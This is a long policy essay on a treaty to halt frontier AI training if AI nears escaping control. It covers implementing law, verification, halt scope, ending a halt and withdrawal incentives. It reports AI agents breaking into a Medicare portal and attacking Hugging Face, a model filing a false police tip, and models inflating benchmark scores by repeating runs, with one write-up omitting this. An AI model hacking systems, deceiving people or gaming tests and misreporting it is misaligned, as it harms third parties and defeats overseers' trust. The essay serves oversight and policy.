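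The Montreal Protocol also has a more formal procedure, called adjustment, for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they can't, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. An adjustment needs no ratification and binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the depositary notifies them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted both an adjustment and an amendment in London in June 1990. The adjustment took effect in March 1991, and the amendment in August 1992.

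The Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include these adjustments, and it requires the EPA to speed up its own schedule when the parties speed up theirs. In November 1992 the parties moved the deadline for ending production of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, from 2000 to 1996. The EPA issued a matching rule in December 1993. American companies therefore had to obey an EPA rule that Congress had ordered in advance, not the foreign vote itself. The methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments, so they lacked this legal backing.

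An AI statute could use the same structure with much shorter deadlines, since a year is far too long for a halt. Congress could direct the commerce secretary to order a stop once the treaty's authority declares the trigger. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a similar law that required the president to reinstate certain tariffs if he found other countries' tariffs unfair. But an American official made that finding, whereas here the treaty's authority would make it. Letting the secretary decide again whether AI is dangerous would make the statute safer in court, but it would also let the US government veto any declaration. As a compromise, the statute could let the secretary refuse only after finding in writing that the authority had broken the treaty's procedure.

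### Who could stop a training run today

No American official has clear legal authority to order a private laboratory to stop training because its model might escape control. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War because no statute authorized it. A president who halted AI training by decree would face the same objection.

The government can improvise with laws written for other purposes. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes how the government used export controls on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls such powers potentially legally questionable and notes that Anthropic received no due process. The order also concerned who could use a finished model. Similar controls might hinder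 training by excluding foreign researchers, but American employees could continue.

Some members of Congress want to replace this improvisation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. It would have given the federal testing center $100 million a year and required large developers to hire independent auditors. But Bullock found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate. The two sponsors then turned the draft's rules for frontier AI into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

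Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to the power a treaty would need. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or attack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

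The secretary could issue a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the secretary has five days left to issue a final order. If the secretary misses that deadline, the developer can resume training, and the secretary can issue another provisional order only on materially different facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

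Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or $3.65 billion a year for a single continuing violation. A company might pay that to stay ahead of its competitors, but willful violators could also go to prison for up to ten years, which executives may take more seriously.

The Act would work poorly for a general halt because the secretary would need a separate finding of imminent risk for each model. A dangerous result at a Chinese laboratory would give no grounds for stopping an American one. The Act suits the Observatory's 2025 provisions, which pause one model at a time, much better than the TIME version. Even then, the treaty's trigger would have to come late, because an early one such as Wagman's, which compares how fast capabilities and safeguards advance, would rarely meet the imminent-risk standard. The bill also requires the secretary to lift an order once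 the risk is no longer imminent, and the secretary might have had trouble showing at a hearing that it still was after OpenAI had contained the July attack.

The bill's compute threshold could also diverge from a treaty's, because the official in charge could raise it but not lower it. If training efficiency keeps improving 2.5-fold a year, in three years a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ today, and the bill would not cover it.

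Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act could obstruct a treaty. Under it, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, except under Section 8 itself or another law that expressly refers to it. If Congress passed the Act and later passed a law to carry out the treaty without that reference, laboratories could ask a court to block the halt. The case would go to the federal district court in Washington, with appeals to the court that decided *NRDC v. EPA*.

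The draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, would make stopping a model harder. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model's release or use, under damage thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act. But the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court that the risk was imminent, and no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available.

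A court would protect companies from a government that wanted to punish them, which is a reasonable concern after the Fable order. But it would be slower, and judges would have to settle a technical dispute that the institutes may not be able to settle. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also proposes requiring the government to go to court, but it expressly covers halting development.

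Amodei's own position has moved further than his company's draft. In June he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles for legislation:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in companies
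- speed limits on AI that improves itself
- pacing the frontier

Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Amodei's proposal would let the government block an internal training run as well as a release. A qualified agency would follow a defined administrative process to act when a model reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh calls this close to a license to train, because the agency would not need to show an imminent risk. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But the power he outlines would fit a conditional treaty better than the FRONTIER Act does, because it could take effect before disaster was near, although it would still apply to one model at a time.

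| American proposal | What the government could stop | Who decides, and when | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | No clear power to stop a model | Not applicable | Discussion draft; its frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Training, release or internal use | Commerce secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House, not law |
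| Anthropic's leaked draft | Release or use | Federal court, if Commerce shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Draft; Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of it |
| Amodei's November outline | Training or release | An agency, when safeguards do not match capabilities | Principles in an essay, not a bill |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act isn't enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

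### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission keep a model off the European market but gives it no express power to stop a training run. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and it might argue that pausing training is one way to do so. A developer with no model on the European market could probably ignore such an order. The Commission learns about some incidents inside laboratories. For example, OpenAI reported the July attack to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

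Joining the treaty could take the EU a long time. Security remains largely a national responsibility, so all 27 member states would probably have to ratify it alongside the Union. Most of the EU's trade agreement with Canada took effect provisionally in September 2017, and it was still provisional eight years later because several national parliaments hadn't ratified the agreement.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approves important treaties and usually meets every two months, so ratification could be very quick if the leadership wanted a halt treaty. The published rules are less helpful for stopping a training run, because China's 2023 measures on generative AI let regulators suspend services offered to the public but exempt systems that a company develops and doesn't offer to the public in China.

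In practice, the Chinese government can stop companies without a specific statute. In July 2021, four days after the ride-hailing service Didi's shares began trading in New York, regulators ordered app stores to remove its app. A laboratory that received an informal order to stop training would almost certainly obey. But other countries might have no document to inspect, and the government could quietly withdraw the order. A published law would matter in China mainly because it would give the other parties something to check.

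### What must be law before the trigger

Each country with a frontier developer would need the following in force during the dormant period:

- A named official must have the duty, not just the option, to order every developer in the country to stop frontier training after a declaration, including developers whose own models have shown no danger.
- The implementing law must make the treaty's declaration sufficient grounds for that order. It should treat later changes to the trigger or the compute threshold as part of the treaty, as the Clean Air Act does with Montreal adjustments.
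- If the FRONTIER Act passes first, the American law must expressly refer to Section 8.
- The order must take effect within hours, before any hearing, and a lawsuit must not suspend it automatically. The FRONTIER Act already has this second rule.
- The law must cover government and military projects. Powers over private developers would not reach a training run in a defense ministry's own data center.
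- The testing institute needs a legal basis, a budget and the right to examine unreleased models. A House panel advanced a bill in June to put the American center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A LessWrong post argues, in the words of its title, that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.
- Penalties must cost more than a company could gain by continuing to train, and should apply to executives personally.
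- The law should specify whether companies receive compensation. Otherwise they may sue for the value of the training they had to abandon, and a government that fears a large bill may hesitate to give the order.

The treaty could enforce this list by requiring each state to submit a copy of its law implementing the treaty before its ratification is accepted. This would delay entry into force, but every party would have the legal power to comply before any declaration.

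## Carrying out the halt in time, and ending it

A law that lets an official order a halt within hours speeds up only one stage of the process. Before the order, someone has to notice what a model has done and report it, institutes have to confirm the report, and the deciding authority has to declare that the trigger has been met. After the order, companies have to stop their training runs and inspectors have to verify that they did. AI keeps improving in the meantime, so drafters need to know how long the whole process takes before they can decide how early to set the trigger.

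### Two slow reports

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It made the server run instructions sent through the portal's public reporting interface, without an account or password, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the model accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

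OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, when the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to review older training and evaluation records. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox. Officials read the email the next day and alerted the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September, but they did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a full account, and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays inside the government too.

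In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and did little harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

Two incidents are too few to establish a typical delay. They may understate it, since nobody can count undiscovered incidents, but companies probably notice serious incidents sooner. Eight days after the agents had reached Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's security staff received the alert that led them to stop the attack.

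The law does not yet ensure prompt incident reports. LawAI points out that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident suits frontier models poorly, and that developers might not have to report an incident that causes no physical damage. The European Commission's guidelines partly address this problem by including serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure.

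### A budget of about 150 days

The table adds up the time each stage takes, using a real delay where one exists. The last column assumes that evaluators work inside the companies, reporting is compulsory, and inspectors are already at the data centers.

| Stage | Days | Basis for the estimate | Days with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 58 | Medicare breach to its discovery, taken as 15 August | 2 |
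| Reporting | 26 | Discovery to OpenAI's email | 1 |
| Confirming | 38 | Security alert of 19 July to the published findings on the Hugging Face attack | 14 |
| Declaring | 8 | First meeting of WHO's COVID-19 committee to the declaration | 3 |
| Ordering | 1 | Assumes the necessary law is in force | 1 |
| Stopping | 2 | Assumption | 2 |
| Verifying | 17 | Syria's accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention to the inspectors' arrival | 3 |
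| Total | 150 | | 26 |

More than half of the 150 days pass before any government knows about the problem, so a faster vote or a stricter order would not shorten that period. Automatic monitoring might, since the software OpenAI later ran on its records would have raised an alarm before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Confirmation is harder to speed up without losing accuracy. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) note in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the year since the book of the same name, that the details published in August were much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. An authority deciding in July would have had to rely on those first announcements.

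Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they should be able to stop a run quickly and lose only a few hours of work. This also makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the run can later resume from the last saved copy. Inspectors could take much longer to confirm that no other run is continuing elsewhere. In this budget, training stops on day 133, and for the next 17 days each government must rely on the others' assurances that they have stopped.

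The total could easily be wrong by months. Some stages can overlap, which would shorten it, for instance if institutes begin their tests as soon as the first report arrives. But the total also assumes that the authority is willing to act, and the governments that restored UN sanctions on Iran waited years before they acted.

### How far AI could get in that time

The ability to do AI research matters especially here because a model that has it can speed up the development of its successors. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this ability, how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results. The model being tested receives a research problem and decides what to try, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs the experiments. The work stops after 40 hours of use on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

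Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared 20 models with the best human attempt on each of eight such tasks. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing work has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025. An ability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) over *m* months, so at that rate the multiplier would grow by a factor of 2^(4.9/3), or about 3.1, in 150 days (4.9 months).

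| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in 150 days | Growth in 26 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency in choosing experiments | 3.0 months | 3.1 times | 1.2 times |
| The same, fastest plausible trend | 1.7 months | 7.5 times | 1.4 times |
| The same, slowest plausible trend | 5.0 months | 2.0 times | 1.1 times |
| Length of cybersecurity tasks | 8 months | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Final score on Sherburn's research tasks | 14.6 months | 1.3 times | 1.04 times |

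If efficiency in choosing experiments were the trigger, it would have to be set at about a third of the dangerous level under the slow process, but could be set at about 80% under the fast one. The final scores from the same experiments suggest much less urgency. Both trends can be right, because when more computing brings diminishing returns, a slightly better result can be equivalent to many extra hours of computing.

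In September 2026, Amodei warned of an internet takeover within 6 to 12 months, that is, between March and September 2027. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A 150-day process starting on 5 December would end on 4 May, after that period begins, while a 26-day process would end on 31 December, before it. The estimate is one executive's worry, and he gave no calculation for it. He based it partly on AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

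The research group Epoch AI found that AI models' ability to automate AI research still has large gaps. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can make a discovery on their own. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a method for improving a model after its initial training. The benchmark was a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but only 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, and it seems to have copied earlier work. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably learned the human method from their training data still did not match it, which suggests that they have trouble carrying out ideas, not just finding them.

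Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they call its progress exceptionally fast. Their result is compatible with Sherburn's. In TasteVal, the model starts with a defined problem and leaves the programming to another agent, whereas Epoch AI's test required the model to carry out the whole project. The two studies also tested different models.

Other results support Epoch AI's caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for employees. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,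 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure, so the parties to a treaty could not count on noticing when the gaps close.

This evidence is a reason to doubt that AI research will soon run away from human control, but it is less reassuring about Amodei's scenario. To build a network of hijacked computers, agents need to be good at hacking and able to work together, but they don't need to invent a new training method. Models can therefore fail Epoch AI's test and still become dangerous within the 150 days.

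### What must already be running

The shorter process requires governments to know, before any declaration, where the chips are, which data centers could train a frontier model, whom they may send as inspectors, and how to tell training from ordinary use. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on the verification of nuclear weapons agreements and similarly recommends preparing the technical work even when a political opportunity seems unlikely. It also proposes an exchange between verification experts.

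*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a post for general readers, argues that a slowdown by one country alone would not work. It reviews checks that one country can make by itself and checks that need the other's cooperation, then combines them in a scenario that begins after a warning shot. A conditional treaty could instead put the cooperative checks in place before the warning. Negotiating access only afterwards would add another stage to the time budget.

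Some of the checks are ready. Scher (2025) explained in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that large data centers are hard to hide. An H100 draws about as much electricity as an average home, so a data center with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town, and companies usually announce such projects anyway. New chips are traceable because very few factories make them. Scher estimated that about three produce the main processing component. Inspectors could record everything that leaves those factories, but they would also need access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips.

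AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes further and argues that a slowdown needs no new technology. It proposes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies. They could question employees, enter data centers, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. It says that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments. Inspectors would also compare chip makers' sales records with the chips that companies declare, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further check.

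One objection is that inspectors would learn trade secrets. AI Frontiers answers that secrets already leak as employees change jobs and publish research, and that spies could steal the rest. This is a fair reply about what a rival would learn, but a government might still refuse to officially give inspectors access to secrets, particularly those of military projects.

The logs are also too long for people to read in full, so AI Frontiers suggests letting the company's own AI agents or trusted outside ones search them. This is risky because both models in Owen and Bye's test repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their records show that they had predicted this would inflate the result. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention it. People would have to check at least a sample of the agents' reports.

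Without inspectors in the building, it is much harder to tell what chips are doing. Scher described three possible methods:

- Chips could report their own workloads. Current chips are not secure enough for this, since the government that owns them might tamper with them.
- Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips, which would obstruct training but not ordinary use.
- A company could hand over a record of its computations, and inspectors could repeat a small part of them to see whether the results match.

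The second method works because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. A run with 100,000 exchanges would take five years. A written answer to a user is a few kilobytes, so the limit would hardly affect customers. But if developers learned to exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the same run would need 200 exchanges, which would take less than four days. Scher raised this possibility as an open question, since methods for training across distant sites are improving.

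The third method needs few checks. If 1% of the entries in a company's record were false and inspectors repeated the computations for 300 randomly chosen entries, they would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false entry. These checks would not reveal computations on chips that the company had never declared.

| Method | What it can establish | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
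| Power use, satellite images and public records | Where large data centers are | Works now |
| Factory and sales records | How many new AI chips exist and who bought them | Works now, with access to the factories |
| Inspectors inside laboratories | What declared teams and chips are doing | Possible now if governments agree |
| Limits on connections between chips | That separate groups of chips are not training one model | Needs research |
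| Repeating part of the computations | That a company's record is accurate | Needs research |
| Reports from the chips themselves | What each chip has computed | Needs more secure chips |
| Search for small groups of chips | That no small hidden site exists | Uncertain |

American and Chinese researchers have begun to work on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn general aims into claims that another country can check, and how to verify those claims through oversight, proofs or infrastructure. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely on people and paperwork for verification, with automatic methods added during the dormant period as they become reliable.

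### What has to stop

"Stop frontier training" could mean only a ban on new large training runs. AI would still improve in at least four ways under such a ban.

The halt order has to apply to training runs already in progress, each of which should stop at its latest saved copy. If the order exempted them, companies could start their largest runs as soon as they heard that an institute was investigating. They would have 46 days to do so, which is the time the time budget above allows for the investigation and the declaration. Those runs would then produce the most capable models months after the halt began.

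Post-training also has to stop, or at least require permission, because companies could otherwise keep improving the models they already have. But a complete ban would also block post-training that makes models safer. AI Frontiers would allow safety training and narrow scientific work as long as the model's general capabilities did not increase much. Inspectors would measure those capabilities before and after the training. Institutes would have to set the allowed increase carefully, because many small gains could add up to a large one.

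A company barred from training could still have thousands of agents, running on its newest models, write software, run small experiments and plan the next model. Internal use could also be the immediate danger, as in July, when the agents did their damage while OpenAI was testing them. Scher said that a ban on training alone suits a world where nobody has yet trained a dangerous model, and that the line has to be drawn somewhere else once one exists. Under a conditional treaty, one will probably exist by the time the halt begins, because an institute will usually declare the trigger after finding a dangerous model. The halt should therefore require companies to shut that model down and secure its weights. For other recent models, AI Frontiers suggests limiting how long agents may work unsupervised and how much computing power they may use inside the company, and banning them from starting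 training runs.

Research on algorithms is the hardest part to stop. If training efficiency kept improving at the rate given earlier, two years of unrestricted research would let a developer match the results of a given training run with less than a sixth of the computation. Scher argued that banning only large runs or only research would let progress continue through the other. He thought a research ban "only a little crazy", since governments already forbid some kinds of research, but called verifying it a weak point of the plan. Inspectors can see which experiments use many chips, but not the ideas a researcher works out on paper and saves for later.

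A practical rule might cover experiments above a certain size and exempt theoretical work. It would slow research on algorithms without stopping it, so governments would have to expect training to be more efficient when the halt ended.

Customers could keep using older models that the institutes have found no reason to withdraw. That would preserve much of the companies' income, which would probably make the halt easier for governments to obey. Safety research would also continue, and Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" for it. But the results of Baig and colleagues suggest that people would still have to choose most of the research projects.

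### How the halt ends

A halt could end when somebody proves that training is safe, when a fixed term expires, or when governments vote to end it.

Requiring proof of safety to end a halt fits the treaty's purpose best, and both Cass-Beggs and colleagues and Barten propose it. By contrast, a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, described in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, prohibits training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP unconditionally. A halt that ends on a condition may still amount to a permanent ban if nobody can meet the condition, which is a real possibility while evaluations cannot certify safety.

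A more modest standard would require developers to fix the failure that caused the halt. After an attack like the one in July, they might have to explain why the agents acted as they did, and show that a retrained model does not repeat the behavior in tests they have never seen and that monitoring would catch it if it did. Institutes could check all of this, but the next model might fail in some other way.

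A fixed term gives companies and investors a date to plan for, which makes it the easiest to accept. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. But the term would expire whether or not they had made progress. A fixed term also gives every company a reason to prepare for the day it ends, which adds to the compute overhang discussed earlier. At the rates given there for chips and algorithms, a training run after a two-year halt would be equivalent to one about 12 times as large before the halt, on the same budget (1.4² × 2.5²). If companies had also kept tripling their budgets each year, the factor would be about 110.

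If governments vote on whether to continue the halt, the result depends greatly on what happens when they disagree. Suppose the United States and China vote every six months, and each has an 80% chance of wanting the halt to continue, independently of the other and of earlier votes.

| Rule | Chance that the halt survives one vote | After two years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lapses unless both vote to renew it | 64% | 17% | 0.01% |
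| It continues unless both vote to end it | 96% | 85% | 44% |

The two governments want the same thing under both rules, but the first rule probably ends the halt too early, and the second might keep it for a decade. Real votes would not be independent, because a government that wanted to resume training in one vote would probably want to in the next. An early end would still be more likely under the first rule than the second, but long deadlocks would be more common than if votes were independent.

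Which risk is worse depends partly on how much harm a permanent halt would do. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A permanent halt would delay some of those cures, even if it exempted specialized medical systems, and resuming later would not help people who had already died. But resuming too soon could cause the loss of control that the halt was meant to prevent. It also seems more likely than a permanent halt while the most powerful parties have the largest companies, since both governments would be under pressure to let those companies train again.

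Drafters could make the default change after two years. Until then, the halt would continue unless both governments agreed to end it, which would give safety research time to catch up when it is furthest behind. After that, the halt would lapse unless both governments agreed to renew it, so neither could keep it in force alone.

They could also lift the halt in steps. The first training run after the halt might use at most twice the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) of the last run before it. Institutes would test the resulting model before allowing another doubling. A 12-fold increase would then take four steps, or about a year if each took three months. Institutes would need good estimates of how much algorithms had improved, which companies would have a strong incentive to understate.

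## Keeping parties from withdrawing or cheating once the halt applies

Every way of ending a halt assumes that the parties have obeyed it until then. But a promise to halt is easy to sign, and it takes effect only when an institute finds that people are close to losing control of AI. By then, the systems will be far more valuable to companies and armies than they were at signing.

The usual reply is that the same finding should frighten the government that wants to continue. A government gains little from a system it can't control, and its own country would be among the first to suffer if the system escaped. If so, governments would comply with a halt partly out of self-interest after a convincing warning, depending on how large they judged the danger to be compared with the gain from continuing.

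### When it pays to comply

Suppose a government considers training in secret during the halt. Let *G* be its gain from continuing, *q* the chance that others detect it, and *S* the penalty if they do. Let *r* be the added risk of catastrophe from its training, and *L* its own loss in a catastrophe. It has reason to comply if

*qS* + *rL* > *G*.

If *G* = 100, *S* = 80, *r* = 3% and *L* = 1,000, then with a 60% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 48 and the expected loss from catastrophe is 30. The total of 78 is less than 100, so the government cheats. With a 90% chance of detection, the total is 102, which is just enough to make the government comply.

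The result is very sensitive to *r*, the number that governments will know least about.

| Added risk the government believes in | Expected loss | Chance of detection needed for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | Even certain detection is not enough |
| 2% | 20 | 100% |
| 3% | 30 | 87.5% |
| 5% | 50 | 62.5% |
| 8% | 80 | 25% |
| 10% | 100 | None |

Two governments could read the same test report and one could put the risk at 10% and the other at 1%. The first will stop without inspectors, while the second will cheat even under perfect inspection unless the penalty rises. A government might also accept that frontier training is dangerous in general but think its own developers are careful enough to manage it, which lowers only its own *r*.

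*L* includes only the government's own loss. If the whole world would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, a 1% risk gives the world an expected loss of 100, which equals the government's gain, but the government counts only its own share of that loss, which is 10.

The finding that triggers the halt can raise *G* as well as *r*. With these figures, each extra percentage point of risk offsets 10 units of gain. If the finding doubles the perceived risk to 6%, the total at a 60% chance of detection rises to 108 and the government complies. If the government also concludes from the finding that the next model is worth 150, it cheats again.

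This is another reason to base the trigger on failed correction. Evidence that developers could not stop their agents mainly makes a model seem more dangerous, but evidence that a model can do AI research by itself also makes it more attractive. Even frightening evidence may persuade only the party closest to it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training, but its rivals did not.

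A government that fears a rival is cheating is less likely to comply, for two reasons. If the rival is training anyway, a government that stops may fall dangerously behind, so *G* rises. Its own training also adds less risk, so *r* falls, because the rival's training already endangers everyone. Suppose a rival's cheating would raise *G* to 150 and cut *r* to 1%. A government that was sure the rival was cheating would compare 82 with 150, even at a 90% chance of detection, and resume training. A government that only suspected cheating would weight the two cases by their probability, and in this example a probability of about 3% that the rival is cheating would be enough to make it cheat too.

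A government facing a larger penalty would tolerate more suspicion of its rival before breaking the treaty. Raising *S* from 80 to about 93 would keep the government in compliance until it thought there was a 20% chance its rival was cheating. Inspections also help, because they raise a government's own chance of being caught if it cheats and lower its suspicion of others.

The formula changes if a government leaves the treaty openly. Other parties are certain to detect this, but a state that withdraws lawfully has broken no duty, so they may have no agreed penalty to impose. That leaves only *rL* to weigh against *G*, which is 30 against 100 in the first example. Strict inspections and heavy penalties for cheating are of little use here, because the government can withdraw instead of cheating.

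### What the law says about leaving

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may withdraw under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the departing party must give 12 months' notice. Omitting the clause might therefore bind parties more firmly than including one, but a government that wanted to leave could argue that a treaty on national security implies a right to withdraw.

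Arms control treaties usually let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". The notice period is three months in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, as Scher and colleagues note, 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention and one year in the Outer Space Treaty.

A clause that lets governments withdraw over extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject suits a conditional halt badly. A finding that AI is close to escaping control is plainly such an event. Unless drafters exclude it, a government could cite the finding that started the halt as its reason for leaving.

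A government could also try to withdraw by claiming that circumstances had changed. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention permits this only if the change was fundamental and unforeseen, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected this argument when Hungary used it to try to escape a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on dams along the Danube. The argument should be even weaker against a halt treaty, because its parties foresaw the trigger and wrote it into the treaty. It would be stronger if a country outside the treaty unexpectedly took the lead in AI, so the treaty should cover that case too.

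The third route is a rival's breach. Article 60 lets a party suspend a treaty of this kind if another party's serious violation radically changes every party's position. If China secretly resumed training, the United States could lawfully resume too. But an accusation of breach may be mistaken or a pretext, and unless the parties have accepted a court's jurisdiction, nobody can settle the dispute in time.

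A government can use the notice period to prepare for what the treaty bans. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, citing a Russian missile that violated it. The treaty ended on 2 August, and on 18 August the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty had banned. A country leaving a halt treaty could likewise collect data, write code and assign chips during the notice period, then start training the day after it ends.

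### How often states leave

States regularly withdraw from treaties, but most treaty commitments last. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted more than 1,500 denunciations and withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral agreements since 1945. For a narrower set of 2,579 treaties, states deposited 74,255 ratifications between 1945 and 2010 and withdrew unilaterally 572 times, less than once per hundred ratifications.

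The record for international organizations is similar. Good Authority reports 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, by 127 countries from 90 organizations, with no increase in the last 10 to 15 years. A brief from United Nations University (2026) adds that governments often threaten to leave and usually don't. Leaving harms a state because other countries and investors become less confident that it will keep its commitments.

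These rates are probably too optimistic for a halt, because they include many treaties that require little of their members in an ordinary year. A better guide is how states behave when a treaty starts to forbid something they badly want.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. After inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, it gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993. It suspended the notice in June, during talks with the United States, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The talks led to a 1994 deal that froze its plutonium program in exchange for fuel and reactors, but the deal broke down in late 2002 over a suspected uranium program. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving and that it needed only one more day of notice, because it had already served the rest in 1993.

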